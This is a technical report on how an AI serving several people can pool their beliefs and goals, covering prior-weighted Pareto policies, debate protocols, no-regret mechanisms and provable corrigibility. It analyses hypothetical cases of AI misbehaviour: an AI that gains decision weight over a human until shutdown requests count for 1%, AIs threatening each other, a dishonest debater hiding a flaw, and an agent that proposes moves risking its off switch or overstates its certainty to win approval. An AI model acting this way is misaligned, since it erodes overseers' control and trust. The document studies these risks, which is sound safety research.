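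In 1955, twelve years before his first paper on incomplete information, Harsanyi proved a theorem about a planner who acts for a group. Suppose that the planner and every member rank gambles by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the members are. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, which Mongin (1994) writes as

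u = Σ a_i u_i + b

The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the odds of each gamble. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates it for an AI that acts over time. A policy is a rule for what the AI does after anything it might observe. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. When people have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

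Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will work indoors tomorrow. A full day of its work is worth 30 to either of them, half a day 20, and none 0. If the robot weights their interests equally, splitting the day scores ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 and giving it all to one owner scores ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15, so the robot splits the day whatever the weather.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

Now suppose Alice thinks it is 90% likely to rain in the morning and Bob thinks it is 10% likely. Each knows the other's forecast, and neither wants to change their mind. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum, but one in which each person's utility is averaged with that person's own probabilities:

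w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]

The AI can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can deliver form a convex shape. Any point on the outer edge of that shape maximizes a weighted sum of the two expected utilities for some pair of weights.

To see what the AI does after an observation *o*, split each expectation by what the AI might observe:

E_A[U_A] = Σ P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o]

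After seeing *o*, the AI should therefore choose the action that maximises

w_A P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) · E_B[U_B | o]

Each person's weight has been multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob had made the same forecast, the two factors would be equal and their relative weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose the weights start out equal and it rains. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. Giving Alice the whole day scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it, so she gets the robot all day. If it stays dry, Bob gets the robot all day.

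Alice and Bob both prefer this arrangement beforehand, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an even split would give them 20 each. They have in effect placed a bet, as people with differing priors generally can. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can do as well for both. Their own example has the same numbers but concerns the colour of a cake.

The disagreement changes the robot's choice only if it is large enough. If their probabilities were 60% and 40%, each would expect only 18 from the bet, so the robot would still split the day.

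Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that an AI following this policy acts as if it were sure that either the world works as Alice believes and her goals are the right ones, or it works as Bob believes and his are. The AI then treats rain as evidence about whose goals to serve, although neither owner thinks the weather matters to that.

Critch also warns that people might misreport their beliefs. In an example constructed for this report, Alice believes rain is 90% likely but tells the robot 50%. If it rains, the robot weights Alice and Bob 5 to 1, and she still gets the whole day. If it stays dry, the weights are 5 to 9, close enough for the robot to split the day. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect from reporting honestly. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split.

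### When the AI is one of the parties

Critch and Russell have people or countries in mind, but an AI with goals of its own could make the same kind of deal. In this report's own example, a human starts with 99% of the weight and an AI with 1%. Each day, something happens that the AI had given a probability of 80% and the human 60%, so the human's weight relative to the AI's falls by a quarter. After 16 days the two weights are about equal, and after 32 days the AI has 99%.

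The human could have signed this deal willingly, because no one, going by their own probabilities, can expect their share of the weight to fall. The AI can gain weight without deceiving anyone, by forecasting better, and those forecasts may have nothing to do with the decisions at stake. If the human later wants to switch the system off, the policy will give that wish a weight of 1%.

A human who recognised the AI's skill in advance would have adopted its forecasts, so the two would have had nothing to bet on. People who are confident and wrong face the greatest risk.

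If the AI and the human have the same utility function U, the shift in weights doesn't harm the human's goals. The formula then reduces to the expected value of U under a mixture of their beliefs, and the weights change through ordinary Bayesian updating about whose beliefs are more accurate. The human loses influence over the forecasts, but the system still pursues U.

### The robot on the ice

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and ran it in a frozen-lake grid world. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed moves fail 20% of the time.

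In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8. After eight moves, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned toward goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had assigned failure zero probability, so that owner's weight dropped permanently to zero.

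Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner expected at each step, by running 100 simulations under that owner's beliefs. In the first world, the second owner stayed hopeful until the agent turned, and then their expectations fell sharply. In the other, the first owner's expectations collapsed after one move. They note that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. The policy is Pareto-optimal only as judged at the start, so it depends on both owners keeping a commitment that one of them will probably regret.

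### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The case for shifting weights rests on the Pareto principle, under which a planner should prefer whatever everyone prefers. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that this principle is too broad. In his example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life, and the rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin calls this agreement for contradictory reasons spurious unanimity, and holds that it gives a planner no reason to build.

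*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not duelling and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. Yet their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins.

The robot bet has the same structure. It produces a total value of 30 in any weather, while an even split produces 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each expects the other to lose.

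Neither paper concludes that a planner should forbid such plans. Mongin says that spurious unanimity doesn't commit the planner to the opposite preference, and Gilboa and colleagues say only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel. A defender of Critch's policy can reply that the robot belongs to Alice and Bob, who know each other's forecasts and are free to bet. That reply is stronger when they are betting a day of the robot's work than when they are betting control of a powerful AI, because the loser may then have no chance to win anything back.

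Current training methods can't detect the problem, because preference data don't include people's reasons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. If everyone in Mongin's country prefers the answer "build the bridge" to every alternative, that answer gets the top score, whatever their reasons.

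### Pooling beliefs and goals separately

Economists have a further reason to doubt the Pareto principle here. Suppose a planner must maximise expected utility with one prior and one utility function, and must also follow every unanimous preference. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, the planner generally has to copy one person's beliefs or tastes, or cannot meet both requirements at all. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar conflict even for planners with more flexible preferences. Critch's policy avoids the conflict by not keeping a single prior separate from its goals.

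Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the single prior and weaken the Pareto principle instead. Their planner has to follow the group's unanimous preference only on choices where everyone agrees how likely each outcome is. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when its prior is a weighted combination of the members' priors and its utility is a weighted combination of their utilities.

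With equal weights, the robot would then put the chance of rain at 50% and split the day in any weather. An AI that pools beliefs this way still learns who forecasts well. If it rains, Bayes' rule makes Alice's beliefs count nine times as much as Bob's. If she now thinks a flood is 80% likely and he thinks it is 20% likely, the AI puts the chance at 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. But the weights on their goals stay equal. Likewise, between the human and the AI, the better forecaster would come to determine the forecasts but would gain no extra weight for its goals. The drawback of pooling is that Alice and Bob each expect 20 when they could have expected 27.

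Pooling can also go badly wrong when people have private evidence, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Two people take turns drawing a ball from an urn and replacing it, and a planner sees neither draw. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and the question is whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who draws a white ball thinks this only 10% likely, because the other person would have to draw one too. If both report 10%, the average is also 10%. But each would report 10% only after drawing a white ball, so two white balls were drawn and the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection to the weakened principle of Gilboa and colleagues, under the name "complementary ignorance". An AI should therefore collect people's evidence before it pools their beliefs.

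### One belief under which everyone gains

A less demanding test doesn't require the planner to have its own prior. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept a change if everyone it affects prefers it and there is a single belief, whether or not anyone holds it, under which all of them would gain.

A start-up investment in their paper passes the test. Agnes has an idea that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. Barry puts up the money in return for half the profit. She thinks success is 90% likely and he thinks it is 30% likely, but the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because it would be worthwhile for both if they agreed on any probability above 1/6.

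The robot bet fails because no single probability of rain makes it better than an even split for both Alice and Bob. Alice benefits only if rain is more than 2/3 likely, and Bob only if it is less than 1/3 likely. The duel fails for the same reason, since each man would need a chance of winning above 5/6, and they can't both have one.

The result depends on what the bet is compared with. Suppose that, without a deal, Alice and Bob would each buy an inferior robot worth 5. The bet then passes the test, because it would be worth 15 to each of them if rain were 50% likely. This matters because Critch and Russell mainly want to make a shared AI attractive enough that rival countries don't race to build their own. Sharing can pass the test without any bet, because an even split is worth more than 5 under every belief. The test only rules out switching from the even split to the bet.

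Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong propose a stricter version, which requires the single belief to be a mixture of beliefs that people actually hold. The robot bet still passes against the inferior robots, since 50% lies between 10% and 90%. Another stricter version requires everyone to gain under each person's belief. The bet then fails, because by Alice's forecast Bob can expect only 3. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prefer their looser test partly because, if each person may be mistaken, all of them may be. Their test also needs only people's utilities and consent, not their probabilities, so Alice couldn't manipulate it by misstating her forecast.

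### Two AIs with one goal

People who can't agree to share one AI may each build their own and agree on the goal both AIs will pursue. Jesse Clifton argues in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that this isn't enough, because the AIs may still form incompatible expectations about each other if their builders gave them different priors. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem.

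In a simple case constructed here, two companies' AIs each control a dam on the same river, and both want to maximise the same measure of public welfare:

| | Heavy rain | Light rain |
|---|---|---|
| Both release water | 10 | 4 |
| Both hold water | 4 | 10 |
| One releases, one holds | 0 | 0 |

One AI assigns heavy rain a 90% probability and the other assigns it 10%. If each assumes that the other shares its prior, one releases water and the other holds it. The result is 0 whatever the weather, while any matching pair of actions would have produced at least 4.

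Clifton's example is a threat between AIs whose builders have different interests. One AI demands resources and says it has committed to doing serious damage if the other refuses. The target can't tell whether the commitment is real. In numbers added here, the target would lose 10 by giving in and 40 from the damage, so it gives in only if it thinks a real commitment is more than 25% likely. Suppose the threatener believes the target puts this probability at 50%, but the target puts it at 10%. The threatener commits, the target refuses, and the damage follows, which is the worst outcome for both. This can't happen in Clifton's model if the two have a common prior that both know, because the target would give in at 50% and the threatener would not commit at 10%.

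The harm comes from a mistake about the other side's prior. A threatener who knew that the target's prior was 10% would hold back regardless of its own prior, so disclosing priors would prevent this disaster even if they stayed different. At the dams, the AIs would discover the mismatch if they disclosed their priors, but they would still need a way to choose between releasing and holding the water.

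Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on how to set a common prior for the most dangerous encounters between AIs. They could agree on a formula that scores candidate probabilities against data both AIs have seen, and use the probabilities that score best. Averaging the probabilities the AIs report would work poorly, because an AI facing a threat gains by understating how credible it finds the threat.

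In the comments on the post, one reader, who was preparing a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that developers who can coordinate this closely could deploy one AI instead. The same reader saw differing priors as part of a larger problem, that an AI may not know what kind of partner it faces. Others replied that agreeing on a prior for a few critical encounters may take far less coordination than agreeing on everything, and that having many AIs avoids a single point of failure and a concentration of power. A single AI would operate both dams consistently, but the two companies would still have to agree on whose forecast it should use.

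## Which guarantees need no shared prior?

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson wrote that game theory would become more realistic only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions about what players commonly know, such as the probabilities they assign to each other's preferences and information. Many read this view, known as the Wilson doctrine, as a call for "detail-free" rules that work the same way whatever the participants believe. Debate between AIs, no-regret learning and built-in obedience partly meet this standard, but each replaces the shared prior with another requirement.

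### Averages and worst cases

A theorem about persuasion, assistance or competition typically guarantees that the human's expected utility under a prior p, E_p[U], is at least some number c. A stronger kind of theorem guarantees that U(s) ≥ c in every state s. An average of numbers that are all at least c is also at least c, so the stronger theorem guarantees an expected utility of at least c under the human's prior, the AI's prior and the true frequencies.

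In the pump example, suppose the engineer can open the housing and look at the bearing before deciding, at a cost of 0.2:

| | Cracked | Sound | Expected at 10% | Expected at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | +3 | −1 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the housing first | +2.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +1.3 |

Opening the housing comes within 0.2 of the best possible result in both states, so that guarantee holds under any prior. But an engineer who put the probability of a crack at 5% would expect to lose 0.05 by opening it, and would rather leave the bearing alone. Kosterina also studies worst-case planning, in a model where a sender prepares for the worst possible prior, and finds that greater ignorance can hurt both the sender and the receiver.

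The AI also has to behave as the theorem assumes. If it chooses its strategy by expected value, the proof depends on its prior, unless one strategy is best for the AI in every state, whatever anyone else does.

### Why an honest debater can ignore the odds

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. An example made for this report shows how a debate can work without a prior. One AI claims that exactly 40 of the 1,024 readings in a sensor log are alarms, and the judge has time to check only one reading. The AI splits the log in half and states how many alarms each half contains, and the two counts must add up to 40. Its opponent picks a half to dispute, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten splits, one reading is left, and the judge checks it against the AI's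 count.

If the log contains 39 alarms, at least one of the claimant's two counts is wrong at every split. An honest opponent who has read the log can always dispute a wrong count, so the false claim of 40 loses. If the log contains 40 alarms, an honest claimant gives correct counts and wins whatever the opponent disputes. Neither strategy uses a probability. The honest side wins even if the judge initially considered 40 alarms wildly unlikely, provided that the judge reads the last entry correctly.

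Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an interactive proof. A checker with limited time questions a powerful prover, and rarely or never accepts a false claim. Irving and his co-authors proved that, with enough rounds, optimal debate before a judge with limited computing time can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

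The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the problem is. They also proved a theorem for judges whose answers vary at random and formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

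Splitting the argument into parts avoids that work but lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number has no factors, and splits the possible factors into ranges. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that a factor exists, but neither can work out which range contains it. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong but can't say which part is wrong.

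*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the opponent an estimator. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then says whether a probability is too high or too low and picks a subclaim to pursue, until a human judges the last one. If the prover hides one false subclaim among ten and neither side can locate it, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't point to a large error in these estimates, so it gets almost no reward.

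These probabilities only have to be ones that the prover can't tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions, so they need not match anyone's prior. Limits on computation therefore partly replace the shared prior used elsewhere. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and its computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split.

An honest prover wins against any estimator if the prover can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a debate with d levels of splitting, the prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1).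 With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, a small margin for training to detect. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over the training questions. That distribution is just the mix of questions the developers use, so nobody has to believe in it, but a user may ask a different mix. By the same reasoning as the reweighting identity, if 1% of answers are wrong in training and a user asks the questions that produce them 20 times as often, up to 20% of the user's answers could be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) replaces the average with a worst-case guarantee for the same class of stable problems. Its protocol also makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does.

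### Small questions that nobody can check

All these theorems assume a judge who answers the small questions correctly. That is reasonable when the judge can check a reading in a log. But a debate between two AIs about whether an unopened bearing has cracked may depend on how often similar bearings crack, and if no record settles that, the judge must rely on a prior. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts it has learned. If the AI learned those facts in training, it may have no record for the judge to check.

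A second AI isn't always necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops proofs with a single prover for computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes checks that each have a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

Although such a bound holds for any prior, a person's confidence in an accepted claim still depends on their prior. Suppose a claim must pass three independent checks. True claims always pass each check, and false claims pass each one 20% of the time. A false claim then passes all three 0.8% of the time, so passing is 125:1 evidence that the claim is true. Someone who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true would raise that to 93.3%, and someone who started at 50% would reach 99.2%.

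### Judges who already have an opinion

Real judges make mistakes, and strong prior beliefs may be one reason. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650. The participants judged claims as true or false, using claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

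In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the other half, one copy argued for an assigned side, and that side was correct about half the time. Judges recorded their answer and their confidence before and after each session.

| Correct answers | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
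|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser, a significant difference. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant. Much of the mainstream gap arose because a single adviser could mislead judges. When the adviser argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right, only 39.5% of mainstream judges stayed right, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

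The two groups had nearly the same accuracy before any debate, so their broad views about COVID-19 affected their judgments of these claims less than the recruitment suggests. A judge's confidence in a particular answer measures their prior more directly. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of the least confident and 33.3% of the most confident. About 30% of all final answers were still wrong, so these judges were not as reliable as the theorems require, at least for whole claims.

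*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controls for what supervisors believed beforehand and also finds that lower confidence goes with a larger benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a lying debater can win by being more convincing. It adds that most of the positive results come from experiments that create an artificial need for debaters by denying the judge access to the reference material.

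### Doing nearly as well in hindsight

When people make the same kind of decision many times and see the results, the record can replace a prior. Calibration protocols and trials that pick the best AI both use this idea. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) applies it to a principal and an agent, such as a person who sets the terms on which an AI earns its reward and the AI itself. In each round, the principal announces a policy, the agent responds, and both then learn the state. The sequence of states can be anything, even one that an adversary has chosen.

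Regret measures how much better someone could have done in hindsight. After T rounds, the principal's regret is

max_p (1/T) Σ_t [V(p, y_t) − V(p_t, y_t)]

where p_t is the policy in round t, y_t is the state, and V is the principal's payoff after the agent responds. The maximum runs over policies that the principal could have kept in place throughout, and the comparison takes account of how the agent would have responded to each.

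Suppose that replacing a cracked bearing earns 3, replacing a sound one loses 1, and leaving a bearing alone earns 0. If 40 of 100 bearings are cracked, replacing them all would earn 40 × 3 − 60 = 60. An engineer who trusted a prior of 10% and left them all therefore has a regret of 0.6 per bearing. An AI that replaces 50 bearings, 30 of them cracked, earns 30 × 3 − 20 = 70, which is better than either replacing or leaving them all. It also has no swap regret, which means that it couldn't have gained by switching all its decisions of one kind to the other. Leaving the 50 it replaced would have given up the 70, and replacing the 50 it left, 10 of them cracked, would have lost 10.

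Known algorithms push swap regret toward zero on any sequence of states, so both a person and an AI can achieve this without knowing the other's prior. The principal keeps a calibrated forecast of the state, treats it as if it were a common prior, and picks the policy that works best even if the agent's response falls short of its optimum by a margin ε. If the agent knows no more than the principal, and leaving out constants, the theorem gives

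principal's regret ≤ ε + (agent's regret + forecast error + rounding error) / ε

If the bracket adds up to 0.01, the best margin is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. The forecast error shrinks over the rounds, and if the agent's regret is also low, the bound can approach zero.

The AI that replaced the right bearings breaks the condition on knowledge. Of the bearings it replaced, 60% were cracked, against 20% of those it left, so it must have known something or been very lucky. Private knowledge makes an ordinary benchmark too easy, because an AI can meet it without using all it knows. The AI could then work well under one policy and badly under another, and still show no regret under either. Camara and colleagues therefore hold the agent to a stricter benchmark, which counts anything its behaviour under other policies would reveal that it knows. When the agent may know more than the principal, their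 bound includes a term that never vanishes, though a common prior would not remove it either.

Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, assume instead that the agent has "no secret information", so that its actions look almost unrelated to the states once the policy and the principal's recommendation are fixed. They show that low swap regret alone is not enough, even in a simple contract problem. Assuming both low swap regret and no secret information is still weaker than assuming a common prior. But people consult an AI largely because it knows things they don't, so for alignment the assumption of no secret information may be just as hard to accept as a common prior.

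Their method also avoids exponential dependence on the number of states. For contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of the proceeds, it no longer requires the agent to settle near-ties in the principal's favour. The principal's regret then falls in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. At that rate, reducing regret to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds, and halving it again takes 256 times as many. Averaging over so many rounds can also hide a disaster, because if payoffs run from −1 to 1, one catastrophe in a million rounds changes the average by at most two millionths. Like calibration protocols and trials, the method needs outcomes that appear soon enough to learn from.

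### Obedience without uncertainty

In the off-switch game, an AI defers because it is uncertain, so a confident AI may stop deferring. Designers could instead make obedience part of the AI's goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that obey a shutdown button, and it calls this approach orthogonal to the off-switch game. It also describes an agent that provably meets all its requirements but is still harder to correct than its designers would like.

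Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five aims, in order of priority:

- wait for human approval
- keep the off switch working
- tell the truth
- avoid side effects that are hard to reverse
- do the task well.

Each aim has its own score, and the AI maximises a weighted sum. The weights fall steeply enough that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval. For the dam, where filling the reservoir is worth +10 or −20, weights of 84, 50, 42, 41 and 1 meet the paper's conditions if every harmful side effect subtracts a full point. An AI that waits then scores at least 84 − 42 − 41 − 20 = −19 on these aims, even if everything else goes wrong. An AI that acts alone scores at most −84 + 42 + 20 = −22. This comparison uses no probabilities, so the AI asks first even if it is 99.9% sure that the dam is sound.

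The AI's beliefs matter more for the second aim. Nayebi defines its score as minus the change in the AI's estimated probability that the switch works. As printed, the definition counts the switch as working if pressing it leads to an "off" state, but it also counts any state that pressing it leads to as "off". Every switch therefore works by definition, and the score is always zero. The theorem still holds for a single decision, because the rules of the game ensure that waiting leaves the switch intact.

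A repaired version would define "off" separately, such as the AI having stopped running, and would then depend on the AI's prior. In an example constructed for this report, an AI can propose moving its software to another computer, which would be worth 7 to the task. The engineer sees a 30% chance that the off switch won't reach the new computer, while the AI sees a 0.1% chance. With a penalty weight of 50, the expected penalty is 15 by the engineer's estimate and 0.05 by the AI's, so the AI proposes the move. The engineer can refuse, but only if they think to ask about the switch.

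The AI's confidence also affects what it tells people. Suppose the engineer will approve filling the reservoir only if the AI says the dam is sound, and the AI is 99.9% sure that it is. Silence counts as truthful, so by making the statement the AI loses 42 × 0.002 = 0.084 expected points for truthfulness, but it gains 9.97 from the approval. It therefore says the dam is sound, although the engineer's prior gives a 50% chance that it isn't. Nayebi's proof replaces false statements with true ones and leaves everything else unchanged, but an AI that can't see the dam's condition can't do that. A weight of 5,000 on truthfulness would stop this AI, but not a more confident one.

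Developers would also have to train models to compute the scores, and Nayebi proves that the chance of failure stays small if the models' errors are small. With the weights above and perfect planning, keeping that chance below 1% requires the total score to be accurate to 0.0015 points in every possible situation, but testing can only sample situations. Larger weights would widen the margins but also magnify the errors. The theorem for many rounds is even narrower, because by the calculation here its conditions can hold only if the AI values each round at less than a tenth of the one before, unless designers cap later rewards. Nayebi puts the limit at a third, without accounting for the requirement that the first three weights exceed the fourth.

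Nayebi also proves that obedience doesn't ensure a good outcome, using an AI that always waits for a person who always says yes. A further result is that the human at least breaks even on average if the human blocks every action with a negative expected value and shutting down does no harm on average. The proof uses the same probability distribution for the human's expectations and for the average gain. Suppose half of all dams are sound, but an engineer without an inspection puts the probability at 90%. The engineer will approve every proposal to fill a reservoir and lose 5 on average, even though the AI asks each time.
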